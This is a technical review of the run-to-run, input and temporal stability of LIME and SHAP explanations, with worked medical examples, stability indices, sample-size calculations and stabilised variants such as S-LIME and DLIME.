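# How stable LIME and SHAP explanations are in real-time medical diagnosis and driving

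## How LIME and SHAP explain one prediction, and what makes an explanation stable

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Both are feature attribution methods, which score each input, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, for its contribution to that prediction. LIME dates from 2016 and SHAP from 2017. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) compared ten explanation tools by their user-given stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and these two had the most.

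LIME and SHAP are mainly used on black-box models, meaning here models that the explanation method can only query: it supplies inputs and reads outputs, with no access to what happens in between. Suppose such a model puts a patient's risk at 15%, against an average of 10% for all patients. A doctor learns little from that number alone. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, illustrates what SHAP would add: age raised the risk by 2 percentage points, blood pressure raised it by 4, and current medication lowered it by 1. The doctor can compare this list with what she knows about the patient. The primer also describes a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific artefacts in chest X-rays instead of signs of disease, a kind of fault that a good explanation can expose.

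The list is much less useful if medication moves to the top when the same method is run again, or when the heart rate is one beat higher. The way the two methods calculate their scores explains how this can happen.

### LIME

LIME relies on the idea that a complicated model may look simple in the neighbourhood of one input. It works in four steps.

1. It makes many altered copies of the input, called perturbed samples. For text it removes words, and for images it greys out patches of similar pixels. For a table of numbers, the common version draws each feature from a normal distribution fitted to the dataset, independently of the other features.
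2. It runs the black-box model on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It weights the copies, so that those close to the original count for more.
4. It fits a small linear model to the weighted copies. This is the surrogate model, and its coefficients are the explanation.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, who introduced the method, write its objective as

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

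Here $x$ is the input, $f$ is the black-box model, and $G$ is the family of candidate surrogates, of which $g$ is one. The function $\pi_x$ measures how close a perturbed sample lies to $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ in that neighbourhood, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The explanation $\xi(x)$ is the surrogate that makes the sum of loss and penalty smallest. For linear surrogates the loss is a weighted squared error:

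$$\text{loss}=\sum_{j} w_j\,\bigl(f(z_j)-g(z'_j)\bigr)^2,\qquad w_j=\pi_x(z_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z_j)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The sum runs over the perturbed samples, and $w_j$ is the weight of sample $j$. $z_j$ is the sample in the form the model takes as input, and $z'_j$ is the same sample as a string of ones and zeros that records which parts of the original are still present. $D$ is a distance, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows.

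The penalty $\Omega$ is zero for a surrogate with at most $K$ features and infinite otherwise, which keeps the explanation short enough to read. Finding the best $K$ features exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with the Lasso, a regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares. The version for tabular data fits the weights with ridge regression instead, which shrinks all the coefficients slightly.

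A user of LIME must thus choose the number of samples, the distance measure, the kernel width and $K$, and no theorem determines the right values. The samples are also random, so two runs fit their surrogates to different data. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear surrogate may not exist if the black-box model is highly non-linear even close to $x$.

### SHAP

SHAP starts from the game theory problem of how to fairly divide a payoff that several players earn together. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that only one rule meets a short list of fairness conditions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to machine learning, treating features as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

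A coalition $S$ is a subset of features that keep their actual values. The others count as absent and take their values from reference examples, the background data. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output under those conditions. With $M$ features in a set $N$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are added before $i$ when features are added one at a time in random order. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when it is added, taken over all possible orders. The scores always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output for the background data, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

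The number of coalitions is a problem because it doubles with each added feature. Padmanabhan and colleagues use heart-disease data with 11 features, which gives 2,048 coalitions. With 20 features, there are more than a million.

KernelSHAP, the version that works on any model, turns the formula into a regression much like LIME's. It represents each coalition as a string $z'$ of ones and zeros, with $|z'|$ ones, and looks for the scores that minimise

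$$\sum_{z'}\pi(z')\Bigl(v(z')-\phi_0-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

The weight $\pi$ is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the fit must pass exactly through both. As a result, $\phi_0$ equals the output for the background data, and all the terms sum to the prediction. Among the other coalitions, the very small and very large ones get the most weight. With 11 features, a coalition of one feature weighs 126 times as much as a coalition of five. LIME's kernel, by contrast, only decreases with distance from the input.

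Lundberg and Lee proved that running this regression over all coalitions gives the exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP usually runs it over a random sample of coalitions, so its estimates have sampling error.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents TreeSHAP, an algorithm for models built from decision trees. TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute SHAP values exactly instead of estimating them from a sample, so a second run gives the same result. It passes down each tree once, tracking the proportion of all coalitions, grouped by size, that would end in each leaf. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, this reduces the running time from $O(TL2^M)$ to $O(TLD^2)$, which is no longer exponential in the number of features, $M$.

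TreeSHAP cannot explain a neural network, and its values are exact only for a given definition of an absent feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that TreeSHAP supports two such definitions, which give different results whenever features are correlated.

### A worked example

Suppose a model takes two inputs, heart rate in beats per minute and blood lactate in millimoles per litre. Lactate tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen. The model outputs a risk of 0.7 if heart rate exceeds 100 and lactate exceeds 2, and 0.1 otherwise. The patient has a heart rate of 101 and a lactate of 3. The background data is a single reference patient with a heart rate of 80 and a lactate of 1.

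| Values kept from the patient | Input to the model | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (80, 1) | 0.1 |
| Heart rate | (101, 1) | 0.1 |
| Lactate | (80, 3) | 0.1 |
| Both | (101, 3) | 0.7 |

Two features can arrive in two orders. If heart rate arrives before lactate, it changes nothing, because the risk stays at 0.1. If it arrives after lactate, it lifts the risk from 0.1 to 0.7. Its Shapley value is the average of the two changes:

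$$\phi_{\text{heart rate}}=\tfrac12(0.1-0.1)+\tfrac12(0.7-0.1)=0.3$$

The same sum for lactate also gives 0.3. Together with the reference risk of 0.1, the scores add up to the prediction of 0.7.

KernelSHAP gets the same answer using weighted least squares. The two coalitions with one feature each have weight ½, and the constraints fix $\phi_0$ at 0.1 and the sum of the two scores at 0.6. Minimising $\tfrac12\phi_1^2+\tfrac12\phi_2^2$ under these constraints gives each feature a score of 0.3. There are only four coalitions, so KernelSHAP can use them all and this example has no sampling error.

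LIME's explanation depends on its settings. If the four inputs in the table are the perturbed samples and have equal weight, the best linear fit has a coefficient of 0.3 for each feature, like SHAP, but an intercept of −0.05. This surrogate predicts 0.55 for the patient, where the model outputs 0.7, and a negative risk for the reference patient. Suppose we change only the kernel, which sets the weights, so that the patient has weight 1, a copy with one altered feature ½, and the copy with two ¼. The coefficients then rise to 0.4 each, and the surrogate's prediction for the patient to about 0.63.

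Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 online participants a nearly identical model, in which fever and cough together raised the risk of a disease from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an even split. But a score of 0.3 does not show what would happen if treatment corrected one value. Bringing either the heart rate down to 80 or the lactate down to 1 would remove the whole 0.6. The model contains an interaction, and any method that gives one number per feature has to divide that interaction among the features somehow.

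### Four properties that go by similar names

Researchers use "stability" to mean several different things. Repeat stability is how closely a method's explanations of the same input agree across repeated runs. TreeSHAP's explanations agree by design, while those from LIME and sampled KernelSHAP agree only to a degree.

Input robustness is agreement between the explanations of two slightly different inputs, such as heart rates of 101 and 102. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argue for it because an explanation valid around a point should stay roughly constant near that point. A method that always gives the same explanation for 101 and always gives a very different one for 102 has perfect repeat stability but poor input robustness.

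Temporal consistency means that explanations at successive moments differ only as much as changes in the prediction justify. Suppose the patient's heart rate reads 101, then 102, then 99, while lactate stays at 3. The risk is 0.7 at the first two readings, so moving credit from lactate to heart rate between them would be unjustified. At 99 the risk drops to 0.1, and the explanation has to change with it.

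Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model used, not how well it reflects the disease. Salih and colleagues trained four classifiers to recognise past heart attacks in data on 1,500 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The classifiers had comparable accuracy, but for the same person, LIME scored body mass index as evidence for a heart attack in one and as evidence against it in the other three. All four explanations could be faithful, because each explains a different model.

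The terminology in the literature is easy to misread. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) lists "stability", "explanation continuity", "sensitivity" and "reliability" as names for how an explanation responds to small changes. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses "consistency" to mean agreement between repeated LIME runs.

SHAP's own "consistency" axiom is a different property again. It compares two models on one input. If feature $i$ adds at least as much to every coalition in the second model as in the first, then its score in the second model must not be lower:

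$$v'(S\cup\{i\})-v'(S)\;\ge\; v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\ \text{ for all } S\quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi'_i\ge\phi_i$$

If a second version of the risk model adds 0.1 whenever lactate exceeds 2, the Shapley value of lactate rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and that of heart rate stays at 0.3, as the consistency axiom requires. Some older importance measures for trees violate this axiom. The axiom doesn't cover repeated runs, neighbouring inputs or changes over time, so a proof that SHAP is "consistent" doesn't show that its explanations are stable across any of them.

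### Stable and wrong

A method can produce perfectly stable explanations by ignoring the model. For example, it could assign 0.3 to heart rate and 0.3 to lactate whatever the input. Its explanations would be identical on every run, for every pair of neighbours and at every moment. They would match SHAP's for the patient at (101, 3). For a patient at (80, 3), however, the model outputs 0.1, the same as for the reference patient, so there is no extra risk to attribute, yet the method still attributes 0.6. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that a constant explanation has the least possible sensitivity to the input.

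Their remedy is to measure faithfulness separately. For an explanation $\Phi$ and random changes $I$ to the input, they define infidelity as

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,f,x)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The term $I^{\top}\Phi$ is the fall in output that the explanation implies, and the inner bracket is the fall that actually occurs. When the scores are contributions, as in SHAP, the implied fall is the sum of the reset features' scores. In the example, resetting heart rate alone, lactate alone or both lowers the risk by 0.6 in each case. SHAP's scores imply falls of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, so the mean squared error is 0.06. Scores of 0.6 for heart rate and 0 for lactate would give an error of 0.12. The best possible scores, 0.4 each, still leave an error of 0.04, because no additive explanation can fully describe an interaction. Faithfulness therefore also depends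 on which changes one tests.

Stability and accuracy are separate properties in real methods too. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), KernelSHAP's scores added up to the prediction to within rounding error in all 3,240 explanations. The regression forces them to, so this isn't evidence of stability. LIME's surrogates in the same study had a median local $R^2$ of 0.545, meaning that the typical surrogate reproduced little more than half of the variation in the model's outputs around the input. A repeatable LIME score can still come from a poor fit. An unstable method can also be accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested three methods on simple models whose true feature effects are known, and found LIME both the least robust and the most accurate.

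A more radical objection is that even exact Shapley values mislead. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a small decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute Shapley value is irrelevant to the prediction. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that other classifiers have this defect and that some give a relevant feature a score of zero. The objection depends on a logical definition of relevance, under which a feature matters only if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that suffices to fix the prediction. Shapley values average over coalitions of features, and therefore over inputs unlike the one being explained, where a feature irrelevant to this prediction may well matter. Sarpong and Commey hold that attributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, so they would treat Shapley values and logical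 relevance as answers to different questions. The classifiers are also constructed examples, so it remains unclear how often the defect occurs in practice. The objection still applies to a doctor who reads the top-scoring feature as "the reason" for a prediction, because that reading uses the logical sense of relevance.

Making an explanation more stable can therefore make it worse, but doesn't always. A common technique is to average the explanations of many neighbouring inputs. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that this can drastically reduce faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues found that modest averaging improved both stability and faithfulness in most of their cases.

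### Measures of stability

The simplest measure looks only at what a user is likely to read, the top of the list. If $\text{top}(E,k)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring features in explanation $E$, then the overlap of two explanations is

$$\frac{|\text{top}(E_1,k)\cap \text{top}(E_2,k)|}{k}$$

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) calls this form "feature agreement" and includes stricter versions that also require the same rank or the same sign. The sign can matter a great deal, because two explanations may both list potassium among the top three features while one scores it as raising the risk and the other as lowering it. Some studies use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. Two lists of three that share two features have an overlap of 0.67 and a Jaccard index of 0.5.

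Rank correlation takes in the whole list. Spearman's coefficient for $n$ features without ties is $\rho=1-6\sum d_i^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between a feature's ranks in the two explanations. It equals 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) uses it to compare different methods, optionally on only those features that a user cares about. For repeat stability, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* averages it over all pairs of $R$ runs:

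$$\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\rho\bigl(\xi^{(a)}(x),\xi^{(b)}(x)\bigr)$$

$\rho$ can be high even when the main reason given for the prediction changes. For example, if two runs rank 11 features and differ only in the order of the top two, $\rho$ is still 0.99.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, designed two measures for that method in particular. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) checks whether repeated runs select the same features. With $m$ runs that each keep $p$ features, it is the average overlap over all pairs of runs, on a scale from 0 to 100:

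$$\mathrm{VSI}=\frac{100}{\binom{m}{2}}\sum_{\alpha<\beta}\frac{|F_\alpha\cap F_\beta|}{p}$$

$F_\alpha$ is the set of features that run $\alpha$ selected. Three runs that choose {heart rate, lactate}, {heart rate, lactate} and {heart rate, age} have pairwise overlaps of 1, ½ and ½, so their VSI is 67. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) checks whether a feature's coefficient is the same from run to run. It places a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient, finds the share of pairs whose intervals overlap, and averages these shares across features.

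Both indices need careful interpretation. Visani and colleagues tested them on a loan-default model with 20 features, of which LIME kept 7. Choosing 7 of the 20 at random would give an average VSI of 35, so scores in that test should be compared with 35 rather than zero. Noisy fits can produce a high CSI because their intervals are wide and overlap easily. The designers also caution that agreement between runs does not show that LIME approximates the model closely. A VSI measured on one model is not a reliable guide to the VSI on another. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) computed the index for explanations of two classifiers across a range of datasets, and LIME's values on the two had a correlation of only about 0.43.

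For input robustness the usual measure is the local Lipschitz ratio of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector of scores for input $x$. The ratio is the largest change in scores per unit of change in the input, within a small distance $\epsilon$:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x-y\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|_2}{\|x-y\|_2}$$

A lower ratio means a more robust explanation, but no single value is ideal, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the ratio only to compare methods. The features also need a common scale, or a change of one beat per minute will count as much as a change of one millimole of lactate. A large ratio can come from a jump in the model's output rather than a fault in the explanation. In the worked example, SHAP gives (0.3, 0.3) at a heart rate of 101 and (0, 0) at 100 because the model's output drops from 0.7 to 0.1 between them. Padmanabhan and colleagues likewise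 warn of unstable SHAP explanations for patients near a decision boundary.

For methods that sample, noise can also inflate the ratio. Two runs on almost identical inputs differ by their sampling noise, and dividing that noise by a tiny distance gives a very large number. One should therefore measure repeat stability first and treat it as a noise floor. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* does this in a test that replaced exact ages with age bands. When the bands held equal numbers of people, the change in LIME's scores was smaller than LIME's own noise for every number of bands tested.

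Whether an explanation counts as stable can depend on the measure used. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared repeated KernelSHAP runs on a neural network for tabular data. The share of comparisons that exceeded the study's baseline for disagreement rounded to zero when measured by the distance between score vectors. When measured by the top three features, it was 28% on a German credit dataset, 30% on a diabetes dataset and 49% on a larger credit dataset. Small shifts in score can reorder features with similar scores, and the study found that the top feature could also change. The top-$k$ measure is more relevant when a doctor or driver sees only a short ranked list. A single pair of runs is also weak evidence. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) ran each method 50 times per data point to estimate how its scores are distributed.

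### What "real time" means

All of this takes computation, and the time available for it varies. People use "real time" to describe a hospital risk score that may be updated once an hour, a bedside monitor that may deliver a reading every second, and a vehicle's camera that records 10 to 30 frames a second, or one every 33 to 100 milliseconds. The longest of these intervals is about 100,000 times the shortest.

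If one query to the model takes a millisecond and the queries run one after another, LIME or KernelSHAP needs five seconds for an explanation based on 5,000 perturbed samples. Ribeiro and colleagues used that number of samples in an early timing test. Five seconds is fast enough for the hourly score, but in that time the monitor produces five new readings and the camera 50 to 150 new frames. To keep up with the camera, the method could use only 33 to 100 queries per explanation, which would increase the sampling error. Checking stability takes several times as long, because every index of repeat stability needs several runs. Visani and colleagues needed more than ten seconds on a laptop to compute theirs from ten runs.

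The time budget for an explanation is the longest delay after which it can still serve its purpose, and the interval between predictions is only a rough guide to it. A doctor who opens an hourly score at the bedside will wait a few seconds for an explanation, even though the next score is up to an hour away. An engineer who investigates a car's sudden braking the next morning can run the computation all night on a single frame.

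## Why the same input can get different explanations

LIME and KernelSHAP both use random samples, so two runs on the same patient can give different scores. How much the scores differ depends on the model, the settings and the number of samples. In published tests, the results range from no change to a different top feature in most pairs of runs.

### Sources of variation in LIME

The surrogate's coefficients vary mainly because the black-box model is not linear, so the surrogate's errors differ from sample to sample. The model usually adds no noise, because it returns the same output for the same input. If it were exactly linear, an ordinary least-squares fit would recover the same coefficients from any adequate sample.

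The risk model from the worked example (0.7 if heart rate exceeds 100 and lactate exceeds 2, otherwise 0.1) is a simple example of this. Suppose a run of LIME draws just three copies of the patient: one that keeps both values, one that keeps only the heart rate, and one that keeps neither. The only linear function that fits all three outputs has a coefficient of 0 for heart rate and 0.6 for lactate. If the next run replaces the copy that keeps only the heart rate with one that keeps only the lactate, the coefficients are 0.6 for heart rate and 0 for lactate.

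Real runs use many more samples, but the same effect remains on a smaller scale. Visani and colleagues build their analysis on the standard variance of weighted regression coefficients, which they then adjust for LIME's ridge penalty:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta)=\sigma^2\,(X^{\top}WX)^{-1}$$

$X$ contains the perturbed samples, $W$ contains their kernel weights, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gap between the surrogate and the model. The variation therefore grows with $\sigma^2$ and shrinks as the samples become more numerous or more spread out.

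LIME adds a second random step when it explains tabular data. By default, the software sorts each numerical feature into bins, such as "heart rate 95 to 110", and samples the bins. Because the black-box model needs actual numbers, LIME then draws a random value from inside each sampled bin. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) identifies this step as an extra source of instability. Two copies of the patient might both fall in the 95-to-110 bin, one with a heart rate of 97 and the other with 105. If lactate stays at 3, the model outputs 0.1 for the first and 0.7 for the second, but the surrogate receives identical rows for both. For images, the algorithm that divides the picture into patches can also be random.

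Feature selection turns small differences between samples into large differences between explanations, because a feature is either included or left out. The Lasso adds features one at a time, always adding the one most strongly correlated with the surrogate's remaining error. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) isolates this step with a toy model, $t=x_1+0.75x_2+0.7x_3$, whose three inputs are independent. A least-squares fit on all three would return the exact coefficients every time. But with 1,000 samples per run, the Lasso picked $x_3$ before $x_2$ in roughly 20% of runs, because chance correlations in the sample outweighed the small difference between 0.75 and 0.7.

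The kernel width is a fixed setting, so it causes no variation by itself, but it determines how many of the samples effectively count. A standard estimate of the equivalent number of equally weighted samples is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of each sample. For a patient at the centre of the data and two features measured in standard deviations, a thousand samples are equivalent to about 556 with a kernel width of 1 and about 10 with a width of 0.1. Adding features reduces the number further, to 53 for ten features and a width of 1.

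A very narrow kernel can also reduce every score in an explanation to zero. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME* (here "Smoothed LIME", not the other method with that abbreviation), explained a random forest trained on data about wines. Changing the kernel width from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features, and at 0.1 every score was zero. They attribute the zeros to the weight concentrating on the original input, which leaves the surrogate almost nothing to learn from. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, point to a contributing cause. When all the weights are tiny, the ridge penalty dominates the fit and pushes the coefficients towards zero. They argue that LIME doesn't need the penalty, because the penalty is meant for noisy data and the model's outputs contain no noise.

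A wide kernel no longer picks out a neighbourhood when there are many features, because the nearest and farthest samples lie at almost the same distance from the input. When Visani and colleagues applied LIME to a credit model with 100 features, most of the features got low, nearly equal scores, so their ranking could easily change.

### The S-LIME experiment

Zhou and colleagues measured the combined effect using the Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic) dataset, which has 569 cases and 30 features. They trained a random forest of 500 trees on 80% of the cases to classify tumours as benign or malignant, and it was about 95% accurate on the rest. They picked one test case at random and ran LIME on it 100 times. Each run used 1,000 perturbed samples and kept the five features that the Lasso selected first.

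Only three features appeared consistently across the 100 runs. The other two places went to various features, and even the three regulars changed order.

In a second test, with 20 runs, Zhou and colleagues compared the feature lists at each length from one to five, using the average Jaccard index over all pairs of runs. They did the same for S-LIME, their stabilised method, which could use up to 10,000 samples. They later repeated the comparison on 50 randomly chosen cases.

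| Length of list | LIME, one case | S-LIME, one case | LIME, 50 cases | S-LIME, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

In the first column, LIME chose the same top two features in every run but did not always rank them in the same order. The value of 0.61 means that one feature came first in 15 of the 20 runs and the other in 5. A doctor who ran LIME once would have had a one-in-four chance of seeing the less common order. The 50-case averages are a better guide to how LIME typically behaves on this forest, and they show considerably more agreement, at 0.90 for the top feature.

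The type of model also matters. In tests on one case per model, the five-feature lists had an average index of 0.55 for a small neural network and 0.18 for a support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes with a curved boundary. Agreement was also poor for a recurrent neural network that predicted sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. The index for the top feature alone was 0.37 for one patient and 0.31 for another.

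LIME's explanations are sometimes more stable than this. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a forest of decision trees to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 50 runs per defendant, LIME consistently selected the same five features, which included race, age and the number of prior offences. For one document in a text classification task, it selected the same three words in all 100 runs.

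Zhang and colleagues also showed that a feature LIME selects often may still be irrelevant to the prediction being explained. In their synthetic data, a few features divided the cases into six groups, and different features determined the label within each group. LIME often selected the dividing features, even where they had no local effect. When the researchers drew the perturbed samples ten times closer to the input, LIME recovered the locally important features in the group they tested.

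### KernelSHAP's random coalitions, and why TreeSHAP has none

KernelSHAP's explanations vary between runs because each run samples different coalitions of features. With 20 features, a run that evaluates 2,000 coalitions covers about 0.2% of them, and the next run covers a different 0.2%. The variation shrinks with fewer features, since 2,000 coalitions are nearly all of the possible ones when there are 11. KernelSHAP has no kernel width to choose and, in its basic form, no feature selection.

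Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, ran KernelSHAP 250 times on one prediction from a census income dataset and split the error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the average estimate and the true Shapley values, and variance is the scatter of the estimates around their average. Nearly all the error was variance, so the runs scatter around the true values and a larger sample brings them closer. Covert and Lee also derived a version with provably no bias, but they recommend the original because the unbiased version had significantly higher variance.

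TreeSHAP is exact and samples no coalitions, so it returns the same scores whenever the trees, input and background data are the same. Redrawing the background data for each run would make the scores vary, because that data defines what it means for a feature to be absent.

Exact explanations are available more often than the literature on LIME might suggest. The breast cancer model, for example, was a forest, so TreeSHAP could have explained it without varying between runs.

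### LIME and KernelSHAP on the same predictions

A 2026 comparison, *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, tested both sampling methods on models that predict how an ongoing process will end, such as whether a customer will accept a loan offer. It used 22 datasets and two classifiers, a neural network and XGBoost (a model built from decision trees). For each dataset, it explained ten correctly predicted cases ten times each, using different random seeds. KernelSHAP ran out of memory on 12 of the datasets.

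The table gives the averages of the published stability indices (VSI), converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method and datasets | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, all 22 | 67 | 87 |
| LIME, the 10 that KernelSHAP completed | 80 | 86 |
| KernelSHAP, the same 10 | 72 | 93 |

Both methods were more stable on XGBoost. On the neural network, KernelSHAP was less stable than LIME on average because of three datasets with more than 300 types of event, where KernelSHAP averaged 28 and LIME 80. On the other seven datasets, which have 26 types or fewer, KernelSHAP averaged 90 and LIME 79.

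LIME's index of 80 on the three large datasets is also misleading. The study added events in order of score until they were enough to determine the prediction, then computed the index on the resulting sets. For LIME on the neural network, those sets contained on average 83% of the events in a case. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 83%, so LIME's agreement was no better than chance. KernelSHAP's sets contained about 15% of the events, so its index of 28 was poor but above chance. KernelSHAP's index on these datasets rose to 85 when XGBoost replaced the neural network, although the study concludes that KernelSHAP depends less on the type of classifier than LIME does.

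### How many samples settle the order of two features

Sampling variance falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ samples, so sampling error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and halving the error takes four times as many samples. Covert and Lee proved the $1/n$ rate for the unbiased version of KernelSHAP and presented evidence that the original follows it too.

What this means for a ranked list depends on how close the scores are. Suppose two features have true scores of 0.10 and 0.09, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.02. The difference between the estimates then has a mean of 0.01 and a standard error of $0.02\sqrt2\approx0.028$. The features appear in the wrong order whenever the estimated difference is negative, which has probability

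$$P(\text{swap})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.01}{0.02\sqrt{2}}\right)=\Phi(-0.35)\approx 0.36$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 36% of runs get the order wrong. Sixteen times as many samples cut each standard error to 0.005, and the probability falls to $\Phi(-1.41)$, or about 8%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 43 times the original number.

Two runs are more likely to disagree than a single run is to be wrong, because either one can be wrong. The chance that they disagree is 46% with the original number of samples and still 14% with sixteen times as many. The number of samples needed also rises with the inverse square of the gap between the scores. If the second score were 0.095 instead of 0.09, the gap would halve and each of these targets would take four times as many samples.

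Real errors are not quite independent. KernelSHAP's scores must add up to a fixed total, so overestimating one feature means underestimating others, which tends to make features somewhat more likely to swap ranks. But the calculation still explains why instability concentrates where scores are close. In the S-LIME experiment, the feature ranked fifth kept changing because two features, mean radius and worst concave points, had almost the same local effect.

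### Repairs for LIME

S-LIME keeps LIME's random samples but tests whether there are enough of them. Each time the Lasso is about to add a feature, the algorithm compares the two best candidates. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the strength of their correlation with what remains unexplained, and $\hat\sigma^2$ the estimated variance, per sample, of the difference. The algorithm accepts the leader only if

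$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2> Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}}$$

$Z_\alpha$ is the normal quantile for the chosen error rate $\alpha$, about 1.64 for 5%. The factor of 2 is there because the test asks whether a repeat run would agree, and the repeat would have sampling error of its own. If the test fails, S-LIME estimates how many samples would pass it, generates them and starts again:

$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{z}\right)^2,\qquad z=\frac{\sqrt{n}\,(\hat c_1-\hat c_2)}{\sqrt{2\hat\sigma^2}}$$

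S-LIME makes the running time unpredictable. If the two candidates differed by 0.01 with a standard error of 0.028, as in the calculation above, $z$ would be 0.25 and the formula would require 43 times as many samples, so a run that began with 1,000 would need about 43,000. Two equally important features would never pass the test, so Zhou and colleagues set a maximum number of samples. A run that reaches it finishes without further tests. In the breast cancer experiment, where the maximum was 10,000, the 20 runs of S-LIME still produced two different lists of five features.

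On the sepsis model, a maximum of 100,000 raised the index for the top feature to 1 for both patients. Zhou and colleagues still warn that a linear model with a few features may be unsuitable for a recurrent network.

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) removes LIME's random samples. It sorts the training data into clusters with an algorithm that has no random steps, finds the cluster containing the training case closest to the patient, and fits the linear model to the real cases in that cluster. Zafar and Khan ran DLIME and LIME ten times each on one test case from each of three medical datasets, using a forest and a neural network as the models. The average Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index) between DLIME's explanations was always zero. Between LIME's explanations, it was 9% to 18% for the forests and 39% to 58% for the neural networks.

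The zero follows from DLIME's design and doesn't measure the quality of its explanations. DLIME needs access to the training data, and it fits its linear model to the cases in a cluster instead of LIME's 5,000 samples. All three datasets had only two clusters, so a patient's "neighbourhood" could be half the dataset or more. The hepatitis dataset had 80 usable patients, 64 of them in the training set, so at least one cluster had no more than 32 patients for fitting a model with up to 20 features. Zafar and Khan acknowledge that a small dataset may reduce the accuracy of the fit, but they did not measure how closely DLIME's linear models matched the black-box models.

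*MindfulLIME* (Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar, 2025) applies the same idea to images, where clusters of training cases are less practical. It divides a chest X-ray into patches and links the patches that touch. The algorithm, which has no random steps, first blanks out one patch at a time. It keeps the altered image only if the classifier still gives the diagnosis a probability above a set threshold, such as 0.44 for fluid around the lungs. It then also blanks out neighbouring patches, to a depth of two to four levels.

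On 200 X-rays with ten runs each, MindfulLIME had a stability score of 100%, while LIME remained unstable even with 4,000 samples. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar define this score as the average overlap between the explanation and the areas that radiologists had marked. The 100% makes more sense if it means that all ten runs gave identical explanations, because under their definition it would mean a perfect match with the radiologists, which their separate localisation results do not show. In those results, MindfulLIME came closer to the radiologists' marks than LIME did.

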